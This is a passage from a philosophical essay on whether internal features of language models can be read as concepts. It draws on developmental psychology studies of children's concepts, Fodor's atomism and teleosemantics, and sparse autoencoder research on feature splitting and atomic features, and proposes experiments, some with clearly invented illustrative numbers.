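| Raccoon altered to look like a skunk | mostly "skunk" | mixed | mostly "raccoon" |
| Apparent horse with a cow's insides and parents | mostly "horse" | mixed | mostly "cow" |
| Coffeepot rebuilt as a bird feeder | "bird feeder" | "bird feeder" | "bird feeder" |

The older children treated animals as having a nature that surgery doesn't change, and artifacts as being whatever someone has made them into. Their answers about the coffeepot show that they weren't just sticking with whatever a thing was first. The youngest children didn't go by looks alone, since they denied that a porcupine could become a cactus. Some of them may have thought that the operation changed the raccoon's insides. Gelman and Henry Wellman later found that four- and five-year-olds think a dog without its insides is no longer a dog, but a dog without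 its fur still is.

### Enrichment or a new theory

Theory theorists often also claim that children's concepts change the way scientific concepts do when one theory replaces another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many of the main examples of such change are now in dispute. On the rival view, infants start with core knowledge, a few built-in systems for reasoning about things such as objects and number, and children add to these systems as they grow but never fundamentally alter them. A child who learns that parentage matters more than stripes might only be filling in an idea of animal kinds they already had.

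Susan Carey's best replies come from children's ideas about matter. Young children have a single concept that combines weight and density, and adding facts to the adult concept of weight wouldn't produce it. Many say that a small enough piece of styrofoam weighs nothing. Young children also don't distinguish air from nothing. These cases make radical conceptual change plausible in at least some areas. The dispute has only limited bearing on reading features, because someone could sort animals by hidden causes whether they built the theory from scratch or started with most of it.

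### A looks-and-origin test for features

No published study appears to have measured a language model's internal features when a thing's looks conflict with its origin. The design would be fairly simple. Suppose a model has a "goat" feature. A researcher writes four stories about an animal, one for each combination of parents (goats or sheep) and final appearance (goat or sheep). Every story ends with the same sentence, "The animal crossed the yard", and the researcher measures the feature's strength at the word "animal". The strengths in this example are invented.

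| Born to | Looks like | Strength of "goat" |
|---|---|---|
| goats | goats | 4.0 |
| goats | sheep | 2.9 |
| sheep | goats | 1.3 |
| sheep | sheep | 0.2 |

Write $f(o, l)$ for the strength with origin $o$ and looks $l$, and use G for goat and S for sheep. The effect of each is the average change when it switches from sheep to goat:

$$\text{origin} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(G,G) + f(G,S) - f(S,G) - f(S,S)\big] = 2.7$$

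$$\text{looks} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(G,G) + f(S,G) - f(G,S) - f(S,S)\big] = 1.1$$

The two conflict stories are enough to show which effect is larger, because the difference between the effects is $f(G,S) - f(S,G)$, or 1.6. Both stories mention goats and sheep equally often, so a feature that only detected the word "goat" would give a difference of zero. Stories usually start with an animal's birth, and a feature might respond more strongly to whichever kind comes first, so half the stories should describe the animal's looks first. Stories about rebuilt coffeepots would also help, because in those the feature for the new object should be more active than the feature for the original one.

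The theory theory also predicts how a feature will affect later processing. The researcher could ask the model what the animal's young will be, what a vet would find inside it, and what a passing stranger would call it. If the "goat" feature belongs to something like a theory of animal kinds, strengthening it should change the first two answers but not the third.

Keil's own story would make a poor test because models have probably read about it. Han, Ransom and colleagues tried it on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (2023). One answer was that the animal was still a raccoon and another was that it was both a raccoon and a skunk, but neither answer shows whether the model reasoned or remembered the story. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) reports that Google's LaMDA cited published papers when researchers gave it experiments from developmental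 psychology, so the researchers changed the names, objects and colours. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), the model gpt-oss-120B agreed with a unanimous wrong majority only when the prompt named the classic conformity experiment. Changing the animals in Keil's story may not be enough if the plot remains recognizable, so a story about a farmer's odd-looking lamb would be safer than one about surgeons.

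### A right answer, a tracking feature and a cause

Three results of such a test are easy to confuse.

| Result | How to get it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model says "goat" | Ask it | It may remember the experiment or use some other cue |
| The feature follows origin | Compare the conflict stories | Later layers may ignore the feature |
| The feature causes the answer | Exchange its strengths between the conflict stories and see if the answer changes | It may do so only in stories like these |

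*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) draws similar distinctions. It asks whether a model contains sound machinery for a task, whether a particular case activates that machinery correctly, and whether the machinery then controls the output. For each question, it gives examples where performance is misleading evidence. GPT-2 learned to classify film reviews accurately, but it relied partly on actors' names that happened to correlate with good or bad reviews. Conversely, a model trained on Manhattan taxi routes produced impossible turns when researchers forced it into detours, which suggested that it had no street map. Later work recovered an accurate map from its activations and found that the model represented its own position on the map too weakly on the harder routes.

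### The nearest evidence

Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, came closest to the missing experiment. They asked four models questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" The made-up property stopped the models from relying on known facts. Half the questions concerned things outside the category, including some very similar to its members. By one of their measures, based on human judgments, a bee is more similar to the average bird (0.92) than a penguin is (0.82).

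The models gave the answer that category membership requires 79–90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probability of "yes" also had a rank correlation of 0.59 to 0.68 with the human-based measure of similarity, though some of that may arise because members of a category tend to resemble it. Rodriguez and colleagues then searched for a subspace of the activations where copying the contents from one question to another would also transfer the answer. The subspaces they found reflected both category membership and similarity. So something inside these models does more than compare appearances, but it isn't cleanly separate from similarity. The experiment also doesn't show that the models treat membership as a matter of hidden causes, because they could simply have stored facts such as that penguins are birds.

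People's theories also affect which similarities they treat as relevant. They think sharks are more likely to have a bone found in goldfish than one found in wolves, but they don't favor goldfish when the property is a feeding habit, since wolves and sharks both hunt. Han and colleagues tested two GPT models on a handful of such cases. GPT-4 seemed sensitive to causal links between categories, such as rabbits eating carrots, but it missed many of the effects that depend on the kind of property. Both models are now several generations old, and the study looked only at their answers.

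The best evidence that a feature for a hidden cause can drive an answer comes from an experiment with a medical case, which Queloz and Beckmann describe. Anthropic researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku about a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model had to name one other symptom to ask about, and its leading answer was visual disturbances. The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy that would explain these symptoms. But an attribution graph, a map of which features activated which, showed that the symptoms activated a "preeclampsia" feature, which in turn activated features for other symptoms of the disease. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia feature, the leading answer became decreased appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis involving the bile ducts.

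That establishes both a sensible answer and a feature that causes it, which are two of the three results. It is less clear whether the feature tracks the disease or just its usual signs, because the two occur together in this case. A medical version of Keil's experiment would describe a patient with every sign of preeclampsia, then give a test result showing that something else caused them. The evidence also comes from a single prompt, and "the preeclampsia feature" is the researchers' name for several related features they grouped together.

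### Concepts, facts and principles

A theory needs more than one feature. Beckmann and Queloz divide understanding into three tiers. Conceptual understanding requires a feature that unites the different ways something can appear. Understanding the state of the world requires connections between features, such as the one from Michael Jordan to basketball. Principled understanding requires a circuit, a group of components that carries out a general procedure and so replaces many separate facts. The preeclampsia case belongs to the second tier, because its connections concern one disease. A model with a theory of animal kinds would presumably need the third tier, since it should apply "young belong to their parents' kind" to an animal it has never read about.

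Their main example of a principle comes from a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained in 2023 to add numbers modulo 113. This means adding them and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113, so 55 + 71 gives 13. The network soon got every training example right and nearly every new one wrong, as it would if it had memorized the training examples. After about 10,000 passes through those examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to almost 100%.

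The researchers worked out what it had learned. It placed each number at an angle on a circle, so that adding numbers meant adding angles, and going past 113 brought it back round to the start. Its score for each possible answer $c$ to the sum $a + b$ was roughly

$$s(c) = \sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a + b - c)}{113}\right),$$

where $k$ is how many times faster than the slowest circle a given circle turns. With $k = 1$ alone, the right answer 13 scores 1, but 12 and 14 score 0.998, which is too close to be reliable. Faster circles separate neighbours better but bring in false answers from farther away. With $k = 2$, for example, 69 and 70 also score 0.998. On the slow circle those two score almost −1, so adding the scores rules them out. The network combined five circles.

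Larger models have general procedures too. Queloz and Beckmann report a 2026 finding that Llama 3.1 8B uses the same 28 neurons to add plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. To find the month eight months after June, the model adds 8 and 6 to get 14, then converts that to February in later layers. This is surprising because such models arrange the weekdays in a circle, which looks suited to adding days directly. People also expect a theory to cover seemingly unrelated facts with one principle, as this procedure does. These circuits show that a network can replace memorized cases with a rule, but because arithmetic has no hidden causes, they leave open whether any network has a rule about what makes an animal a goat.

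### Whether a collection of shortcuts can be a theory

Models often combine several partial mechanisms instead of following a single procedure. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 uses one pathway to estimate the sum at around 92 and another to determine that the last digit is 5. Together they give 95. Neither pathway can add on its own, and the combination works only if the estimate is within 5 of the correct sum. An estimate of 89 would have led to 85. Beckmann and Queloz regard such parallel mechanisms as normal for language models. Even the Othello model that seems to track the whole board appears to do so with many local rules, some of which apply only when a player has just moved to one particular square.

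They see this as a real difference from human understanding, which philosophers have usually valued for needing few principles. People have to look for simple rules because they can't hold a thousand rules of thumb in mind, a limit that models don't have. In their later paper, they argue that a shortcut can be part of a sound mechanism, as both pathways are in the addition example, and that finding one doesn't show that the model lacks understanding.

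I think they are right about understanding in general, but the parts of a theory must also support one another. Someone who decides that the odd-looking lamb is really a goat should also revise what they expect of its young, its insides and its diet. A set of shortcuts might answer each question correctly for ordinary goats, but give conflicting answers when an animal's looks and origin don't match. Claude's addition shows a gap of this kind. When asked how it got 95, Claude describes carrying the one, as children learn to do at school, but it used a different method to get the answer.

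People's theories aren't very unified either. Keil and Leonid Rozenblit found that people think they understand everyday mechanisms until they have to explain them. So it would be unfair to require a model to have a single circuit for a theory. It is fairer to require that its shortcuts give consistent answers across a stated range of conflict cases, including ones that differ from anything in the training text. The addition pathways do well by that standard within their range, but nobody yet knows how the mechanisms for animal kinds would do.

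Parallel mechanisms also complicate the causal part of the test. In GPT-2, researchers ran twenty searches for a small circuit that could perform a task by itself, and found several that barely overlapped. If suppressing the "goat" feature leaves the answer unchanged, another mechanism may have produced it instead, so a negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one.

### Conceptual change and feature change

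Votsis, in *Concept and Feature Change in Scientific and Deep Neural Net Representations* (2025), compares how scientists revise concepts with how engineers revise the inputs to neural networks. Scientists often change which things a concept covers. Ancient astronomers counted the Sun and Moon as planets but not the Earth, and later ones reversed all three decisions. Scientists also split and merge concepts. Galileo separated average from instantaneous velocity, and merged Aristotle's natural and violent motion. Votsis suggests that engineers could likewise widen or narrow what a feature applies to. But Votsis uses "feature" to mean a variable in the training data, so the comparison doesn't automatically apply to directions inside a model.

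The single San Francisco latent and the eleven finer ones that replace it come from autoencoders of different sizes that researchers trained on the same finished model. The model itself didn't change, so this feature splitting isn't a conceptual change like Galileo's. To find conceptual change, one has to compare the same network at different points in its training, as Cammarata did with the neuron that went from "iy" to "do it yourself". That neuron's extension changed a great deal, but nothing suggests that a new theory was responsible.

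The modular addition network is a better candidate. Its early answers came from memorized sums and its later ones from angles on a circle. Memorizing more sums would not have produced the circle, so by Carey's standard this looks like replacement rather than enrichment. To find out when the change happened, Nanda and colleagues disabled either the circle machinery or everything else at various points in training. The circle machinery formed gradually while accuracy on new sums was still poor. Accuracy jumped only later, as training removed the memorized answers. Someone who watched only the network's answers would have thought the change was sudden and dated it too late. This is a reason for caution about children too, since psychologists have mostly had to infer conceptual change from what children say.

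## Reading a feature as an atom without structure

The youngest and oldest children in Keil's study gave opposite answers about the altered raccoon. If the content of RACCOON depended on a child's theory of animals, the two groups would have different concepts and wouldn't really be disagreeing. A conceptual atomist says they share the concept, because RACCOON gets its content from a connection with raccoons, not from the children's beliefs about them.

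### Files and labels

*Atomism, pluralism, and conceptual content*, which argues against atomism, defines it as the claim that a concept's relations to other concepts play no part in making it the concept it is. On this view, ANIMAL is not a part of COW, and someone who stops inferring that watches have batteries still has the concept WATCH. Horsey (2006), in *The Content and Acquisition of Lexical Concepts*, separates two theses in Fodor's version of atomism, that single-word concepts have no internal structure and that their content consists entirely of lawful relations between mind and world. A person could accept either thesis and reject the other.

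Margolis (1998), in *How to Acquire a Concept*, compares a concept to a file in a cabinet. On most theories, the information in the file determines its label. For Fodor, the label depends on what the file is connected to outside the cabinet, so the information could be sparse or wrong. The information still matters because something has to maintain the connection, and nobody detects protons, for example, without believing some physics. Margolis calls whatever maintains the connection a sustaining mechanism. Two people with different beliefs about protons can both have the concept PROTON if each set of beliefs links protons to the concept.

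Suppose neurons for feathers, beaks and nests all feed into a "bird" feature. A prototype theorist might regard these inputs as the parts that make up the concept BIRD. An atomist regards them only as the sustaining mechanism that connects the feature to birds. On this view, the feature would mean the same if training had connected it to birds in some other way.

Atomists took the idea from the philosopher Saul Kripke's work on names. Many people know only that the logician Kurt Gödel discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic. If "Gödel" meant "the discoverer of incompleteness", it would refer to whoever made the discovery. Kripke imagined that a man called Schmitt made it, and that Gödel killed him and published the work. In that case, people who credit Gödel with the discovery seem to say something false about Gödel, not something true about Schmitt. Kripke concluded that a name refers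 through a causal relation to its bearer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some researchers doubt whether everyone shares Kripke's intuition about this case.

### Whether an atom can be learned

Atomism long seemed to imply that people are born with most of their concepts. On most accounts, a child learns a concept by assembling it from concepts the child already has, but an atomic concept has no parts to assemble. Fodor concluded in 1981 that such concepts must be innate. Cowie reports in *Mad Dog Nativism* that Fodor retracted this claim in his 1998 book, and complains that nobody had properly answered his arguments for it. Fodor also needed to explain why people usually get the concept DOORKNOB from doorknobs. If experience merely triggers a concept, through a "brute-causal" process, almost anything might trigger it. Antony (2020), in *Not rational, but not brutely causal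 either*, replies that Fodor overlooked a third kind of process, neither reasoning from evidence nor mere triggering.

Margolis describes how a child might learn an atomic concept such as BEE. The child sees some bees and notices their shape, movement and sound. The child is also an essentialist in Gelman's sense, and so assumes that anything with the same hidden nature as these animals is a bee. From then on, bees cause the child to think BEE. A toy bee may do so too, but the child stops applying the concept to it on learning that it is a toy. The beliefs about shape and sound connect BEE with bees without becoming parts of the concept. The account works best for natural kinds, and Margolis admits that nobody knows exactly what prompts children to look for a hidden nature in some things and not in others.

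The objection that atomism makes concepts innate has little force against atomism about features. A network starts with random weights and no bird feature. Training adjusts the weights until something in the network responds to birds, and the network never has to form a hypothesis out of concepts it already has. A critic could say that later layers build the feature from earlier ones, but an atomist can again call the earlier features a sustaining mechanism.

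### Birds, or birds and bats

A feature that is strongly active on text about birds and weakly active on text about bats might mean BIRD and activate on bats by mistake, or it might mean BIRD OR BAT and be correct in both cases. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. It arises for any theory on which a concept means whatever reliably causes it, because mistakes can be reliable too. In Margolis's example, a crumpled bag that looks like a cat at night reliably makes almost anyone who sees it think CAT, but CAT doesn't mean CAT OR BAG.

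The usual scores for labels make the problem worse. In an invented sample, 1,000 passages are about birds and 100 are about bats. The feature is active on 900 of the bird passages, 60 of the bat passages and nothing else. The label "bird" has a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.90, which gives an F1 of 0.92. The label "bird or bat" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.87, which gives a higher F1 of 0.93. A researcher can always raise precision by broadening a label to cover the feature's errors, but then nothing the feature does would count as an error.

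Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, bring the problem to machine learning. They criticize the hypothesis that large models are converging on a single picture of reality. Supporters of the hypothesis cite evidence that different models increasingly treat the same pairs of inputs as similar, but Landau and Keren argue that knowing two models organize their inputs alike doesn't settle what either model represents. They also cite a finding that larger models allow more accidental correlations, and that much of the reported convergence disappeared once researchers corrected for this. Labels carry the same risk, since among a million latents a few will match almost any property by chance.

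The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* lists several kinds of cause that a theory has to exclude from a concept's meaning. Each has a counterpart in a language model.

| Kind of cause | What sets off DOG in a person | What sets off "bird" in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken identity | A fox in poor light | A vague passage about a bat |
| Association | The question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" | A passage about an empty nest |
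| Direct interference | Microelectrodes in the brain | A researcher clamping the feature |
| A step along the way | The pattern of light on the retina | The word "bird" |

One answer is to count only causes that operate under normal conditions. Researchers do something similar when they label a feature from its strongest activations and ignore the weak ones. But if a feature responds only to birds when the passage is clear, it might mean BIRD IN A CLEAR PASSAGE. Nothing so far explains why clear passages should decide what the feature means in vague ones. We would also expect a feature for flying animals to activate weakly on bats if passages about bats mention flight less often.

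### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own answer is that mistakes depend on correct uses, while correct uses don't depend on mistakes. Bags cause CAT only because cats do. If cats no longer caused CAT, bags wouldn't either, but if bags stopped causing it, cats would carry on as before. As the encyclopedia formulates the theory, a representation means X if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a law that Xs cause the representation.
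2. If anything else causes it, that connection depends on the connection with Xs, and not the other way round.
3. The dependence holds at the present moment, and is not just a matter of how the connections arose.

To apply this to a feature, a researcher would have to break each connection in turn and see what happens to the other. For example, they could find the earlier neurons through which bird passages activate the feature, hold those neurons at their average values, and check whether bat passages still activate it. They could then repeat the test with the roles of birds and bats swapped.

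| Intervention | Strength on birds | Strength on bats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Break the bird connection | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Break the bat connection | 3.9 | 0.1 |

This pattern supports BIRD. If bats still produced a strength of 1.0 after the bird connection was gone, they would be activating the feature independently of birds, and BIRD OR BAT would be the better reading. If both animals activate the feature through the same few neurons, say for wings and flight, breaking either connection breaks both, and the theory cannot determine which reading is correct. Philosophers raise the same difficulty about jade, a name for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that people once could not tell apart. Each mineral's connection to JADE depended equally on the other's, so by Fodor's conditions JADE did not mean jadeite, nephrite, or the two together.

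Margolis's discussion suggests an easier test, which is to see whether the model corrects itself. A person who learns that what looked like a cat was a bag stops applying CAT to it. Most people who learn that jade is two minerals still call both jade, which is good evidence that their concept covers both. A researcher could start with a vague passage about a small creature flying at dusk, add a sentence saying it was a bat, and measure the feature on later words such as "the creature". If the feature drops well below its level after an uninformative sentence of the same length, its earlier activity looks like a mistake. If it stays where it was, that supports the disjunctive reading. The test requires only prompts, so the researcher doesn't have to find separate routes through the network.

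Direct interference poses a more general problem for the theory. An electrode could presumably trigger DOG in someone's brain even if dogs did not, which violates the second condition. In people this is mostly a thought experiment, but interpretability researchers routinely clamp features. Taken literally, the condition fails for every feature they can clamp. A defender could restrict the theory to causes that arrive through the text, but nothing in the three conditions justifies that restriction.

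Critics also ask why foxes should cause DOG only because dogs do, unless DOG already means dog. In a network, a researcher can look for the reason. Perhaps training strengthened the link from "wings" to the feature because that helped with birds, and bats later activated the feature through the same link. The bat connection would then depend on the bird connection only historically, and the third condition excludes such cases. Without that condition, the theory would imply that the salivation of Pavlov's dogs represents food, because they salivated at a bell only because they already salivated at food. If the history is what makes the feature's response to bats a mistake, a different theory has to explain why.

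### What the feature is for

Teleosemantics is the view that mental states get their content from what they have the function of indicating. Similarly, the mercury in a thermometer responds to air pressure as well as temperature, but the thermometer's function is to indicate temperature. In the encyclopedia's example, some rabbits have neurons that fire at the sight of dogs and make the animal freeze. These rabbits survive more often and pass the neurons on, so the neurons acquire the function of detecting dogs, and a fox that sets them off causes a false alarm. Fodor objected that freezing at anything that looks like a dog would save just as many rabbits, so natural selection might have produced detectors of dog look-alikes instead.

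A system can also acquire functions by learning. Fodor objected to this version because learning has no clear end, so no moment separates practice from genuine mistakes. He also argued that if a trainee had met a fox the day before training ended, the fox would have set off the same response as a dog, so perhaps the trainee learned DOG OR FOX. We can't reply that the teacher meant dogs, since the theory is supposed to explain meaning without presupposing it.

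*Making AI Intelligible* carries teleosemantics over to AI systems, and Landau and Keren favour the philosopher Nicholas Shea's version of it. Shea allows functions to come from learning, and Landau and Keren emphasize that the later parts of a system that use a state help to fix its content. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) uses the approach to explain how an internal state could attribute a property to something. Neural networks avoid the first of Fodor's objections, because their training usually stops at a known step. The second objection remains, since the training text surely mentioned bats. But a researcher can measure whether the feature's activity on bats is any use to the model. Let $L$ be the model's prediction loss, and for passages of kind $C$ define

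$$\Delta(C) = \text{average } L \text{ with the feature set to zero} - \text{average } L \text{ with it left alone}.$$

A positive value means that the feature improves predictions. If the value is +0.30 for birds and −0.05 for bats, the feature makes predictions about bats slightly worse and probably survived training because it helps with birds, which supports reading it as BIRD. If the values were +0.30 and +0.10, both responses would improve predictions, which could explain why both survived training, and BIRD OR BAT or FLYING ANIMAL would fit better.

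*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes evidence of this kind. It follows the philosopher Harding's proposal that if shifting a model's internal state towards the true answer improves the model's performance, the original state was probably a misrepresentation. Researchers have made a language model better at matching verbs to their subjects by correcting its internal record of whether the subject was singular or plural.

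What a feature does in the finished model is only indirect evidence of why training produced it. Retraining a small model without any passages about bats would give more direct evidence. If a similar feature forms and responds to bats the first time the model processes text about them, bats can't be part of the reason that feature exists. Saved copies of the model from the original training run could also show whether the feature grew as predictions about birds improved.

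Of the two answers, function is more practical for features. It relies on prediction loss, which training reduced, whereas asymmetric dependence needs two connections that a researcher can break separately. But function doesn't solve the problem of dog look-alikes, because a feature for passages that read as if they were about birds would reduce the loss just as much as a feature for birds.

### Two meanings of "atomic"

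Philosophers call a concept atomic when its content doesn't depend on other concepts. Interpretability researchers also call features atomic, but they mean that a feature's direction can't be broken down into other directions in a dictionary, the set of directions that an autoencoder learns. A feature can be atomic in either sense without the other.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) breaks down a latent for Albert Einstein into directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. The latent's direction therefore isn't atomic. But the concept EINSTEIN is as good a candidate for a semantic atom as GÖDEL, because "Einstein" would still refer to Einstein if historians discovered that someone else had devised the theory of relativity. The first letter of his name is also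 clearly no part of what makes a thought be about him.

For the reverse case, suppose that the directions for "unmarried", "man" and "bachelor" are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). No combination of the first two gives the third, so the "bachelor" direction is atomic in this dictionary. But suppose the network computes the strength of "bachelor" as

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(u + m - 1),$$

where $u$ and $m$ are the strengths of "unmarried" and "man", each either 0 or 1. The result is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. A classical theorist would say that these two conditions give the feature its content, so it has semantic structure even though its direction has no parts.

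### Latents that come apart

Leask and colleagues asked whether autoencoders find what they call canonical units, a set of features that is unique, complete and atomic. Feature splitting had already raised doubts that they do. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters, that split into three in a larger autoencoder, with one responding to letters, one to digits and one to encoded text. If splitting were the only change that came with size, a larger autoencoder's features would just be a more detailed version of a smaller one's.

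To test whether small autoencoders miss information that larger ones capture, Leask and colleagues moved latents from larger autoencoders into smaller ones, a method they call stitching. They used eight autoencoders for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B. If adding a latent improves the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction, the latent must carry information that was missing. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller autoencoder probably already has that information, which is then counted twice. They found many latents of both kinds. The first kind shows that small autoencoders are incomplete. For example, the GPT-2 autoencoder with 1,536 latents has one for "make sure" with no counterpart in the autoencoder half its size. When that latent is active, the smaller autoencoder's error rises by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger one.

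Some latents in the larger autoencoders each resembled several latents in a smaller one, which suggested they were combinations. Leask and colleagues tested this with a meta-SAE, an autoencoder trained on the directions of another autoencoder instead of on a model's activations. They trained it on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 autoencoder and gave it 2,304 directions of its own. It used about four of these, on average, to rebuild each original direction. It split "Rugby", for instance, into sports, sports leagues, references to Ireland, words beginning with R, and actions. A language model given only descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

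These decompositions are informative but far from complete, because the meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the original directions. Leask and colleagues note that they studied only two models and no very large autoencoders. They conclude that larger autoencoders are unlikely to produce canonical units, and advise researchers to choose a size that suits the task.

### A theory of atomic features

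Peng and colleagues argue that the atoms may exist even though autoencoders of different sizes disagree. Their theory starts from a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis:

$$f(x) = A\,z(x).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's vector for a text $x$, the columns of $A$ are the directions of $M$ features, and $z(x)$ lists the features' strengths, at most $K$ of which are above zero. The directions must also be spread out enough that two different lists can't produce the same vector.

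Suppose a rival dictionary describes every text exactly, with $m$ directions and at most $k$ in use at once. If the features occur in all combinations and at sufficiently varied strengths, the uniqueness theorem implies that the rival must be the same dictionary if $m = M$ and $k = K$, if $k < K$, or if $m < M$ and $k < 2K$. The person who coined "sidewalktree" illustrates the last condition, since they would need two words for a lone tree, "nosidewalk sidewalktree".

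The theorem also helps explain why an autoencoder might learn one latent for "blue square" instead of separate latents for "blue" and "square". Let blue be (1, 0) and square be (0, 1), so that the "blue square" latent points along (1, 1). This latent can reconstruct (2, 2) exactly, but for a text that is strongly blue and weakly square, at (2, 1), its closest reconstruction is (1.5, 1.5). A combined latent is always exact only if the two strengths keep the same ratio, which the theorem rules out. Real autoencoders only have to be approximately right, so they may still learn the combined latent because it replaces two latents with one.

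Since no autoencoder is likely to have room for every feature, Peng and colleagues also worked out what a dictionary that is too small should learn. Let $p_i$ be the share of texts in which feature $i$ is active, and number the features from the most common to the rarest. Their recovery principle says that a well-trained dictionary of size $m$ will contain feature $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m), \qquad T(m) = \sum_{j > m} p_j,$$

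where $C$ is a constant. In words, the dictionary finds a feature if it is common enough compared with everything that doesn't fit. The guarantee is weak. If $p_i$ is proportional to $1/i^2$, then $T(m)$ is roughly proportional to $1/m$, so with $C = 1$ a dictionary of 10,000 is sure to contain only about the first 100 features. Dictionaries recovered a much larger share in simulations.

Peng and colleagues tested the principle's three predictions with autoencoders of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, Nemotron and one from Google's Gemini family. They counted two directions as matching if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

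The first prediction is that many features found by a small autoencoder will reappear in every larger one. In the autoencoders with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of directions for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger sizes. The second prediction is that autoencoders trained on different texts will share features. Across pairs of datasets, between 26% and 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation.

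The third prediction is that a large enough autoencoder will contain both broad features and their narrower versions. On average this held for spelling, geography and biological species, where features at every level were easiest to find in the two largest sizes. The prediction also implies that a broad feature lost through splitting should eventually return. This table shows how often the Gemini latent that best matched "begins with a" was active on inputs with each beginning.

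| Latents in the autoencoder | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

In the middle-sized autoencoder, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" responded in most of those cases instead, much as in feature absorption. Peng and colleagues explain the pattern with an example. An autoencoder with one latent for the topic learns "pet". With two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and no latent responds to pets in general. With three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately. Peng and colleagues call the mixed directions molecules, and suggest that the many latents near the Golden Gate Bridge latent that represent places in San Francisco are molecules sharing a direction for the city.

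### Whether the atoms answer the doubts

Both groups expect small dictionaries to be incomplete, since the recovery principle implies that they will lack the rarer features. They disagree about what happens as dictionaries grow. Leask and colleagues found that latents in large autoencoders are often combinations, whereas Peng and colleagues expect separate latents for the parts once an autoencoder is large enough and can use enough latents at the same time. A difference in method may explain much of this disagreement. The GPT-2 autoencoders had about 35 to 44 active latents at every size, while Peng and colleagues raised the limit from 32 in their smallest autoencoders to 128 in their largest. When they also gave the small ones the higher limit, the dip in the table disappeared. Some of the combinations that Leask and colleagues found may therefore come from allowing too few active latents.

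That is a plausible explanation of the combined latents, but not yet a refutation. To show that molecules break up, Peng and colleagues used the directions in their largest Gemini autoencoder as stand-ins for atoms. Those directions can't break up when measured against themselves, so the comparison can't show whether they are combinations too. About 30% of the directions in the 4,096-latent autoencoders also failed to persist, and at least 41% failed to match across datasets. This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees only common features, but it means no particular latent can be presumed atomic.

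A bigger limitation is that Peng and colleagues studied embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector that other programs use for search and comparison. Leask and colleagues studied models that predict text, in which the vector at each position has to help predict the next token. Peng and colleagues call testing activations of that kind the natural next step. Until someone does this, their results are good evidence that stable features exist in embeddings, but only a reason to look for them in the models most interpretability researchers study.

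*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) did examine text-predicting models, two from the Gemma 2 family and Llama 3.1 8B, but it tested a different theory. Its atoms accounted for 99.9% of the variation in activations, compared with 48.8% for ordinary autoencoder features, and scored 99.8% for stability, compared with 68.2%. "Stability" here means that sparse combinations of the directions can't be mistaken for one another, not that another autoencoder would find the same directions. Hu and colleagues also found that, with more data, they needed a larger autoencoder to identify atoms reliably. They take this to mean that more data contains more atoms, but it could also mean that the atoms depend on the sample. A better test would be to train autoencoders of many sizes on one text-predicting model, allow enough active latents at each size, and run a meta-SAE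 on the largest to see whether its latents still decompose into smaller ones.

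## Testing whether a concept contains features as its parts

The concept a latent stands for may have no parts, even if the latent's direction splits into smaller ones, as the Einstein latent's did. Whether it has parts depends on what counts as part of a concept, and Laurence and Margolis distinguish two views. On the containment model, a concept literally contains other concepts, as a sentence contains words. Thinking DROPPED THE ACCORDION requires thinking ACCORDION, just as saying "Tony dropped the accordion" requires saying "accordion". On the inferential model, RED can have COLOUR in its structure just because people are disposed to infer that red things are coloured, so they can sometimes think RED without thinking COLOUR.

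### A rule about occurring together

The containment model makes a definite prediction: if X is part of C, then C never occurs without X. If $f_C$ and $f_X$ are the strengths of the two features, then for every text,

$$f_C > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; f_X > 0.$$

One clear case of C without X is enough to refute the claim that X is part of C. Finding no such case proves much less, because features can occur together for other reasons. In a sample of English text, a feature for English will be active whenever a feature for Tuesday is, but nobody would call ENGLISH a part of TUESDAY.

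An exception also counts against the containment model only if X is a part that C can't lose. Righetti (2024), in *The Mereology of Concepts* (mereology is the study of parts and wholes), asks what kind of parts concepts could have. Some seem permanent. The concept GAME has changed since the 1950s, partly because of video games, but a game is still an activity. Other parts can be lost. Righetti cites the example of roundness, which an orange could lack and still be an orange, whereas a wheel that isn't round hardly counts as a wheel. A "round" feature can therefore be inactive on a text about oranges without contradicting the containment model, but inactivity on a text about wheels would be a problem.

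### The word "short" and the letter S

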